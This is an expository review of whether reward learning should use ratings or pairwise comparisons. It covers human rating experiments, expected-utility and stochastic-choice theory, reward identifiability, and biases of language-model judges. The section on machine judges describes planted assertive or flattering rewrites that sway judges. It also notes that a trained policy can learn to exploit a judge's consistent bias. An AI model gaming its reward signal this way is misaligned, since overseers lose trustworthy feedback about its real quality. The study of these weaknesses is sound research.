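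The revised figure for city distances is hard to reconcile with the combined results, which are the same in both papers. A rank correlation of 0.085 means about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. Averaging the estimates of five people who each misordered about 20% of pairs should give a much better ordering than that, unless a few extreme estimates distorted the averages. This discrepancy makes the most striking number in the original study the least certain one.

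### If comparisons are biased too

People's judgements can be systematically distorted as well as noisy. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models distorted ratings by giving an action with true reward r an average rating of h(r), where h is an increasing function. Better actions still get higher average ratings, but the gaps between those ratings differ from the gaps between the true rewards.

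The main example is h(r) = r², where r is the reward and h(r) is the average rating it receives. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and becomes harder to detect. In the worst case, the loss from choosing inferior actions falls no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. At that rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings. If some actions appear only rarely in the data and ratings sometimes contain extreme errors, a standard cautious algorithm may never find the best action.

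Comparisons do better than ratings if they follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. The loss then falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, so about four times as many comparisons are enough to halve it. But this setup assumes that comparisons have an advantage, because the curve distorts only the ratings.

When Ji and colleagues applied the same curve to both formats, the provable advantage disappeared. For a choice between two actions, they showed that

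ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance of the ratings. Average ratings in this result lie between 0 and 1, so a variance of 1 is already a lot of noise. Even then, an agent needs less than a quarter as many ratings as comparisons.

This result relies on very noisy comparisons. When the distorted values lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that a judge picks the better action at most 73% of the time. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, people comparing circles were right 94% of the time. Learning from a judge that accurate would take far fewer comparisons than the theorem assumes.

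Ji and colleagues conclude from the practical success of comparison-based methods that people's comparisons are probably less biased than their ratings. This is plausible, but systems such as InstructGPT also learned from written demonstrations, so their success may not be due to comparisons alone.

### Translations, where scores held up

Some of the best evidence for scores comes from machine translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translated sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students scored the translations from 1 to 5. Another 14 compared them in 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". Each group judged a quarter of its items twice, so the researchers could also measure how consistent each person's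 judgments were.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Agreement | Scores | Standardised scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Between the most consistent raters | – | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | – | 0.324 | 0.352 |

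Agreement between raters was highest for standardised scores, and self-consistency was higher for comparisons, but neither difference between the two formats was statistically significant. Removing inconsistent raters favoured scores, while removing disputed translations favoured comparisons. The two formats were probably about equally reliable.

The students found comparing slightly easier than scoring, rating it 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Scorers had trouble weighing different kinds of error and judging long sentences with a few serious mistakes. Comparers had trouble when the translations were similar, or similarly bad.

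Kreutzer and colleagues also point out that standardisation can improve scores but not comparisons. Subtracting a strict rater's average from their scores corrects for the strictness, but there is no similar correction for a rater who always prefers the more literal translation.

They then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. The model trained on scores predicted translation quality better, with an absolute correlation of 0.22, against 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons. It also led to a slightly better translation system. BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with scores and to 27.8 with comparisons.

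This advantage probably has little to do with how reliable the students were, because the same gap appeared when a program supplied the feedback without human error (0.26 against 0.13). Christiano and colleagues found the opposite in robotics, but their rewards varied far more in size than a five-point scale allows.

Scores from less careful raters can be much worse. Kreutzer and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to improve product-title translations with about 148,000 ratings that users of an online shop gave on a five-star scale. It failed, and they suspect the ratings were too unreliable.

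### Seeing both or choosing one

Comparison usually differs from scoring in that the rater both sees two items together and has to choose between them. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated these effects. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three settings.

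| Krippendorff's alpha | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement barely improved when translators chose between two translations without marking errors. It improved more when they marked errors in the two side by side, especially for English to German. Side-by-side marking also made them more consistent when the same error appeared in both translations. For Chinese to English, they marked such errors consistently in 27% of cases when working on one translation at a time and in 68% when they saw both. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

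Much of the benefit of comparing may therefore come from seeing translations side by side, which researchers could also let people do when they score. But Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between translations costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

### Paintings and captions

A recent study of art experts gives stronger support for comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types. Each expert scored and compared the same paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, so any difference between the scores and comparisons can't be due to different experts or paintings.

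Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the experts compared paintings and 0.697 when they scored them. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect, and the gap was usually larger for subjective aspects such as artistic conception.

The experts made about 12 comparisons for every score, and more judgements make a ranking steadier in either format. But the researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of each. Some of that advantage may come from the five-level scale, since scoring 50 paintings on it leaves many of them tied.

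The researchers still needed the scores, because comparisons ranked the paintings but didn't show which ones deserved a 4 out of 5. They used paintings on which the experts' scores closely agreed as fixed points and placed the others around them. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale without these fixed points, and by 0.16 points with them.

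Minni and colleagues also found that raters agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them, but their test was much smaller. Eight raters each scored ten captions and compared ten pairs of captions for different images and ten pairs for the same image. Two raters ordered 85% of pairs the same way when the researchers derived the order from scores, 95% when the raters compared captions for different images, and 90% when they compared captions for the same image.

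The 95% figure makes comparisons look more reliable than they are, because many of those pairs were easy to judge. Their captions differed by an average of 2.6 points in reference ratings from an earlier data set. The same-image pairs are a fairer test because their average gap was 1.2 points, slightly smaller than the gap of about 1.4 between the captions that people scored. With so few raters and items, a difference of 5 percentage points is only suggestive.

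Comparing was only slightly faster than scoring in this study, taking about 9.5 seconds per answer rather than 10.2. Minni and colleagues attribute this to reading time, because a comparison requires reading two captions. They cite Bethi and colleagues' study of paintings, in which a score took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

### What a side-by-side view brings out

Raters can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all notice the same trivial feature. Comparisons may encourage this by drawing attention to whatever differs most visibly between two items.

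There is some indirect evidence that people compare more reliably than they score. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same language model responses and found that they sometimes conflicted. Annotators mostly explained their ratings by describing what was good about the response, but explained their rankings by focusing on differences, such as the rejected response being "a bit unnatural". If two responses contain the same factual error, annotators have to choose between them on other grounds, such as tone.

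Length may matter as well. Song and colleagues found that translators who worked side by side agreed most on the shortest passages, and they suspect that longer ones take more effort and strengthen other influences.

Scores have a similar weakness, so none of this shows that comparisons are more superficial. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined how specific kinds of error affected the overall scores people gave responses. Refusing to answer had the strongest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency had much weaker effects. Precise instructions, examples and trained annotators might reduce the problem in either format.

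### Which tasks favour which format

Comparisons seem to help most when a person can perceive the difference between two items directly. Shah and colleagues found some of the largest advantages when people compared the areas of two circles or the pitches of two notes. To judge which of two paragraphs has more spelling mistakes, a person has to count the mistakes in each, so comparing them requires scoring both first. In the revised figures, comparison had an advantage of only 2 percentage points on this task.

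Comparing may also help less when people have to weigh several qualities at once. People judged the taglines on originality, clarity and relevance together, and a translator has to balance accuracy against style. Comparing brought little or no improvement in either case. It clearly helped the art experts, who judged one aspect of a painting at a time. This pattern comes from different studies, so an experiment that varied the number of qualities within one task would be a better test.

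Scores work best when each rater judges many items, because researchers can then estimate how that person uses the scale and correct for it. They also suit tasks in which many items are equally good or bad. Comparisons are safer when many people each judge only a few items, and when the aim is a ranking.

Long responses from language models are more like taglines and translations than circles, because they take time to read and can be better in one respect and worse in another. The evidence so far therefore suggests that comparisons have a modest advantage for these responses, if any. For years researchers hardly checked whether they did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) observed that others had promoted human comparisons for training summarisers and language models without evaluating how reliable those comparisons were.

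## Whether comparisons can reveal how much better

A judge who always ranks outcomes correctly may still reveal nothing about how much better one is than another. Economists argued about whether this matters long before anyone trained a reward model. *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists* outlines the usual history, in which economists treated utility as a measurable quantity from about 1870, Vilfredo Pareto began a shift to using only the order of preferences around 1900, and John Hicks completed it in 1939.

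Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Two years later, Hicks and R. G. D. Allen showed that the theory of demand needs only rates of exchange, not utility numbers. One such rate is the two apples a shopper would give up for one more banana. Squaring all the shopper's utilities changes neither that rate nor what the shopper buys.

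Moscati's *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* traces the modern idea of cardinal utility to a discussion that Pareto himself began about whether people can rank transitions between options. Someone who judges the step from C up to B to be bigger than the step from B up to A is comparing differences without putting a number on either. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reopened the dispute with a theory of choice under risk. Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* points out that order alone cannot model this kind of choice.

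On the usual view, as the philosopher Baccelli describes it, utility differences have to come from choices under risk, choices over time or preferences that add up across separate parts. Otherwise a theorist must assume them. RLHF instead relies mostly on how often judges disagree or change their minds.

### Choices between lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a person's preferences over lotteries to satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity, which a ranking of outcomes also needs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the other two with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

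- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: for someone who ranks the apple over the banana and the banana over the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a toss between apple and chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a cardinal utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

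The standard gamble uses this theorem to measure utility. A researcher offers program B for certain or a gamble between programs A and C, and varies the chance of A. The user who finds B nearly as useful as A takes B at 50%, 75% and 87.5%, and takes the gamble at 93.75%. The switch comes at 90%, so

u(B) = 0.9·u(A) + 0.1·u(C),

which puts B at 0.9 on a scale from C at 0 to A at 1. For the user who needs every case covered, B is at 0.1.

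Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers place an outcome to within one percentage point, and 1,000 responses need about 7,000 answers. Putting 1,000 responses in complete order by plain comparisons can take more than 8,500 answers, although the lotteries would leave very similar responses unordered. The obstacle to using lotteries is therefore how well people answer the questions, rather than how many there are.

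Large differences in value require very small probabilities. Suppose correcting a dangerous medical answer is worth 100 and polishing another answer is worth 0.2, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example. The rater should then be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 1 in 501 chance of the correct medical answer, and otherwise the unpolished answer
- a 1 in 501 chance of the dangerous medical answer, and otherwise the polished answer

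To reveal that the medical correction is worth 500 times as much, a rater has to respond accurately to a chance of 0.2%.

Many people also violate independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second problem only replaces an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

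One explanation is that people act as if some probabilities were larger or smaller than they are, which Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, calls decision weighting. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices. On this curve, a 90% chance counts as about 71%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 26.6% chance as 30%. Suppose someone who follows the curve values B at 0.71. In the standard gamble they switch at 90%, so the researcher records B's value as 0.90.

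The researcher could instead mix each option with a 50% chance of C, so that the person chooses between a 50% chance of B and half the previous chance of A. Independence implies that this shouldn't change the result. But the person weights a 50% chance as 0.42, so the chance of B is worth 0.42 × 0.71, or 0.30, and a 26.6% chance of A is enough to match it. Doubling 26.6% to undo the dilution gives 0.53. The researcher would therefore estimate B's value as 0.90 from one version of the question and 0.53 from the other, when its actual value to the person is 0.71.

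Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by distinguishing the expression of a goal from people's behaviour in pursuing it. This distinction protects the theorem, which concerns preferences that meet the axioms, but not the standard gamble, because a researcher has only people's actual answers to work with.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, avoided stated probabilities. Their participants tossed a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, and the researchers checked that each person treated the two as equally likely. Someone who prefers an even chance of a or d to an even chance of b or c then shows that

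u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d).

A plain comparison involving a coin toss can express Pareto's ranking of transitions, but only if people give both outcomes of the toss equal weight. On Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting curve, the better outcome gets 42% of the weight and the worse one 58%, so the comparison of differences would still be biased.

### How often people choose each option

Choice frequencies offer a way to measure differences without any gambles. Let P(a, b) be the chance that a person picks a over b. The aim is a utility function for which

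P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The economist Gérard Debreu worked out when one exists in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak set out his result, every P must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and three conditions must hold:

1. The options leave no gaps. If b beats a more often than some rate q, and c beats a less often, then some option beats a at exactly that rate.
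2. If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This follows from rearranging the inequality between the utilities, so any utility scale must obey it.
3. P(a, b) and P(b, c) together determine P(a, c), and small changes in them change it only slightly.

The resulting scale is cardinal and doesn't require the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, but it does require many options. The judge in the earlier example prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Without an assumed curve, these figures show only that B lies in the upper half of the range from C to A. To locate B more precisely, a researcher needs a series of intermediate options, each preferred to the next one down 73% of the time. The gap between B and C spans about 3.0 such steps if the logistic curve is right, and about 2.7 if Thurstone's bell curve is. Three options are therefore too few to distinguish the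 two curves, but a long enough set of comparisons could.

The method fails when people always make the same choice. Nearly everyone would take six cents over five, and thousands of dollars over nothing. Davidson and Marschak called it "intuitively absurd" to conclude that the two differences are equal. They suggested excluding such cases but had not worked out how the conditions would have to change. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection to RLHF. Raters nearly always reject both answers with obvious spelling mistakes and answers with dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley-Terry fit treats the two corrections as equally important.

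A series of intermediate answers might help with the medical error, since raters could compare pieces of advice that are only slightly more or less dangerous. The spelling mistake is harder to deal with. Let X be an answer with the mistake, X⁺ the same answer without it, and Y a quite different answer. Suppose raters prefer X⁺ to X 99% of the time and choose equally often between X and Y. Under any utility scale, they must then prefer X⁺ to Y at least 99% of the time, a condition that Davidson and Marschak call strong stochastic transitivity. But correcting one word will hardly change how people choose between two quite different answers. If they still divide almost evenly between X⁺ and Y, no scale fits all three frequencies, because the frequencies partly measure how easily people can tell two options apart.

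Ordinary training data contain few pairs that differ by a single word. If X⁺ wins only slightly more often than X against a wide range of other answers, a reward model fitted to all these comparisons will give the two similar rewards. This limits the error in the spelling example. It helps less with the medical correction, because an answer can't win more than 100% of its comparisons, however much harm it prevents.

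Frequencies are also hard to observe. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak offered participants the same pairs of bets repeatedly. The participants almost always repeated their choice, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. Their remarks suggested that they remembered their earlier answers. In the main experiment, 17 students made 319 choices each and never saw the same pair twice. The researchers could not measure a frequency for any single pair, so they tested whether the choices as a whole were consistent with a utility scale.

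Developers of language models have a similar problem, because raters compare most pairs only once. Reward models compensate by pooling data from similar pairs and many raters, but this mixes each rater's hesitation with disagreement between raters. If 73% of judgements favour short responses, each rater may prefer them 73% of the time, or 73% of raters may always prefer them and the rest never.

### Comparing whole policies

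A judge can also compare the policies themselves, which means weighing the medical correction against the improvements in style. Whitfill and Slocum derive preferences between responses from preferences between models by considering two models that differ on only one prompt. Their impossibility theorem implies that preferences between models can't be derived from preferences between responses.

If the values of improvements add up across prompts, such comparisons can reveal magnitudes without using probabilities. A researcher could ask a rater to choose between the medical correction and one improvement in style, then two, then four, and so on. If the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the rater switches at 500 improvements. Doubling passes that point on the tenth question, but the rater then has to weigh 512 separate improvements against the correction.

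Rare failures add to the judge's work. If a policy causes a disaster in one run out of 1,000, the judge has to watch about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A researcher can save the judge this effort by stating the failure rate, but the judge is then choosing between lotteries with known probabilities, and may misjudge small probabilities as in the standard gamble.

The judge's verdict also provides little information for training. If two models have each answered 1,000 prompts, comparing the models gives one judgment, while comparing their responses prompt by prompt gives 1,000. Whole-policy comparisons are therefore better suited to choosing among a few finished models than to training one. A few could still help set the relative weight of broad groups of prompts, such as medical questions and requests for creative writing.

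### Which missing magnitudes matter

An agent needs to know how much better one option is than another only if a wrong estimate would change its policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assumed that a true reward exists and worked out which reward functions would still be possible after unlimited feedback of various kinds.

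Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Suppose a robot gains 10 points for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving it, with no discounting. For any run that starts and ends outside the kitchen, these points cancel out. More generally, potential shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 wherever a run ends. If Φ is the same for all starting states, this shifts every return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

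| Feedback | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping of this kind, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Choices between lotteries over whole runs | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Comparisons of whole runs, without errors | At least all of these, and possibly the relative sizes of returns |

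As the last row shows, a judge who makes errors can reveal more than one who makes none. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data. Many other patterns of error would not make the judge more informative.

If the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward, the gaps in the first three rows don't affect which policy is best. Error-free comparisons are enough when each action has a predictable result, because the agent only has to find the highest-ranked run it can produce. They may not be enough when results depend on chance, as with the two users who ranked three programs the same way but disagreed about the gamble.

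A gap in what comparisons reveal about the reward can be harmless in the training environment but matter when the agent moves to a new one. For example, if a robot learns in a simulator without stairs, comparing its runs there cannot determine the reward for falling down stairs.

Comparisons do have an advantage over demonstrations here. Suppose an action succeeds half the time during training. An expert's behaviour depends only on the action's average reward, so rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure fit the demonstrations just as well as the reverse. In a new environment where the action succeeds 90% of the time, its average reward is 9 with the first rewards and 1 with the reversed ones. A judge who compares a successful run with a failed one can rule out the reversed rewards.

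### A best policy without a reward

Colaço Carr and colleagues dropped the assumption that a true reward exists and asked which preferences guarantee that an optimal policy exists. They call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as any other from every situation that can arise. Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that such a policy exists.

In the counterexample, chance determines what an agent observes between its two actions. The judge likes one action if a particular observation is certain to occur, and dislikes it otherwise. At the start the observation is not certain, so the best plan is never to take that action. Once the observation has occurred, taking the action is best, so no policy is best at both points.

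A condition they call consistency rules this out. If one lottery is at least as good as another, it must remain so when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Independence is stricter, because it also prevents a clear preference from turning into a tie. For tasks of limited length, they proved that if preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, there is always an optimal policy that never chooses at random. The agent can find it by working backwards from the last step and picking, in each situation, the action that leads to the highest-ranked lottery.

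Some of these preferences violate continuity, so no reward can represent them. One example is refusing to accept a particular risk whatever the gain. A developer might also always choose the model with the lower average harm from errors and consider style only when two models tie on harm. If a reward gave style any positive weight, a large enough improvement in style would outweigh a tiny increase in harm.

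The result supports ordinal methods in principle, because the agent never needs a number. But it requires a ranking of lotteries over runs, which contains far more information than a ranking of single runs. If such a ranking also satisfies independence and continuity, the judge has already supplied the magnitudes by comparing lotteries, which is harder than comparing single runs.

### When preferences fit a reward

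Reinforcement learning usually rewards single steps, so it needs more than a utility for each whole run. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks have no suitable reward based only on the agent's current state and action, and gave efficient algorithms for finding such a reward when one exists.

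Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists exactly when preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth. Their result allows the discount to depend on the step. If a run starts with step t and continues with h, its utility must have the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Adding the same first step to two continuations can therefore shrink the difference between them, but never reverse it.

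An agent that should turn left at one junction and right at another, in either order, breaks this rule because the better second turn depends on the first. The designer can solve this by including the previous turn in the state.

Limits on averages are harder to deal with because they violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to save passengers as much time as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average.

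| Route | Energy used | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 11 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 0 |

The company prefers always taking A to always taking B, because B exceeds the limit. But it prefers B to A when each is mixed equally with C, because mixing B with C uses 10 units of energy and saves 1.5 minutes on average, while mixing A with C saves only 0.5. A designer could subtract 1.5 minutes from the time saved for each unit of energy used, but B and C would then have the same value, and the agent would have no reason to use them equally often.

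*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that a reward function can represent only goals whose values are all comparable and share a common measure. The fifth axiom has no effect for a language model that writes one response to each prompt, because the whole run is a single step, but the other four still matter. A developer who wants the most helpful model whose responses stay below a certain average length has the same kind of goal as the taxi company.

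## Whether machine judges should compare or score

Language models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give, and the psychological case for comparisons applies to them only in part. A person's scale can drift over a long session, but a model usually judges each response with the same instructions and no memory of earlier ones. Like people, though, model judges often give nearly everything the same score, and their answers vary when the question is repeated. Strong models tend to match human preferences slightly better when they compare responses than when they score them, but comparing can make them easier to mislead.

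### From a judgement to a reward

A machine judge can score one response at a time, which researchers call pointwise judging, or compare two responses, which they call pairwise judging. The order of the two responses can affect the verdict, so researchers often run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

A score can serve directly as a reward, while comparisons need a further step, such as training a reward model, using DPO or computing win rates within a group. For 16 responses to one prompt, scoring takes 16 judgements, while computing win rates by comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

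### Planted distractions

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway judges more when they compare answers or when they score them. Their judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, more elaborate or more ingratiating, with instructions to leave its factual content, including any mistakes, unchanged. The table shows how often this reversed the judge's preference.

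| Planted feature | Reversed when comparing | Reversed when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Ingratiating tone | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Low reversal rates could simply mean that scores are insensitive, and a more confident answer may deserve to win some of these comparisons. A second experiment addressed both problems with 400 prompts containing formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only the formatting. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time but called them tied in only 2–7% of comparisons. When a response broke one or two instructions but used an assertive tone, the two larger judges often preferred it to a correct one. When scoring, they still rated the correct response higher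 about as often as before.

Tripathi and colleagues' explanation is that comparing responses amplifies small differences. If two responses are equally good by the stated criterion, their most visible difference may be tone, and a judge that rarely declares ties will use it to pick a winner. If a judge scores each response alone, the contrast can't affect the score. This resembles the worry that people comparing two responses focus on the most visible difference.

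Not every judge avoids ties. In one comparison of two systems in *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 36 ties in 50 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 5. Newer judges may also be less biased toward longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between answers. But they didn't plant distractions, so it is unclear how far Tripathi and colleagues' result applies to these models.

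### Winners with nearly equal scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually declared a winner when comparing them. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair.

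Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates differences in quality. But repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so averages of 50 scores would differ by only about 0.1 if the answers were equally good. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, which suggests that many of the differences were real but small. The study had no independent measure of quality to show which interpretation is right.

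Single scores were also unreliable. Their margin of error was ±1.2 points, several times the typical gap between answers. Making the judges' output as deterministic as possible reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Accuracy in both formats

Data sets with human labels allow a more direct test. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the formats on RewardBench and finds that the result depends heavily on how the scores are read. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, but most systems use only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives the first response an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, and the second an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 7.6 and 8.4.

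The table shows accuracy when the judges answered without writing out their reasoning. For comparisons, the average combines the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

| Judge | Scoring, most likely | Scoring, average | Comparing, most likely | Comparing, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 53.8% | 59.1% |
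| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

With the averages, GPT-4o's advantage when comparing was 2.5 points, down from 5.7. The three small models were more accurate when scoring. Written reasoning helped them compare, but their best results still came from scoring. The researchers suggest that only a fairly capable model can make good use of seeing two responses at once. Reasoning often made scoring worse because it concentrated the probability on one score, which removed information about slight preferences.

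Results for newer models mostly favour comparing, by small margins. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4's ordering of pairs matched that of human ratings 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points more often when it compared than when it scored. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the advantage ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points. Yu's test on spacecraft landings found a larger advantage, 7 to 11 points, for two Gemini models.

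*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between scoring and comparing. Many of its judges gave every response the same score, so their scores could not rank the responses. Judges that varied their scores could do better when scoring than when comparing. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with people on coherence was 0.353 when scoring and 0.245 when comparing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

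### Order effects

Swapping the order of two responses often changes a judge's verdict. When the judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had to pick a winner, the share of verdicts that reversed after the swap ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* how much this depends on the responses. Their easy set has answers from six models of very different ability, and their hard set has six answers from the same model. The table shows how often the verdicts in the two orders disagreed, counting a tie in only one order as a disagreement.

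| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures include disagreement between people, because different students judged the two orders. The hard set resembles reinforcement learning, in which a judge has to distinguish between several responses from one policy.

The direction of position bias can change with the task, so developers can't measure it once and subtract it. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer in Yagubyan's study, although a preference for its own answers may have contributed. When the same model judged summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 83% of its order-sensitive verdicts favoured the second.

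Asking a machine judge to compare the same pair repeatedly in the same order doesn't correct position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts, but both had a strong position bias. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the bias, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves many close pairs undecided.

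Scoring avoids this problem but not all order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines a bias from the order in which the instructions list the possible scores.

### Do the reversals matter?

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that reversal rates make judges look worse than they are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the gap between the two items' values. If the gap is 0.1, the better item should win only 52% of the time, so an occasional reversal is expected and does little harm to the final ranking. If the gap is 3, the better item should win 95% of the time, and a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake.

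One study tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on two collections of 200 texts with human ratings. For texts rated on how easy they were to understand, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict whichever text came first for 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's (0.69). Consistency on distant pairs, but not on close pairs, predicted the quality of a judge's ranking well.

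This is a good defence of comparisons for ranking many texts of varied quality, but it is weaker for training, where most pairs are close. The defence also depends on errors in close pairs cancelling out. Random reversals cancel out, but a judge's consistent preference for confident answers does not, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

Brocai and Becker also found almost no true cycles. Most inconsistencies involved ties; for example, a judge might find A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This is reasonable if the judge can't detect small differences. Tripathi and colleagues had reported that Llama 3 judges broke transitivity in 8–11% of cases, but their count included cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but called A and C tied.

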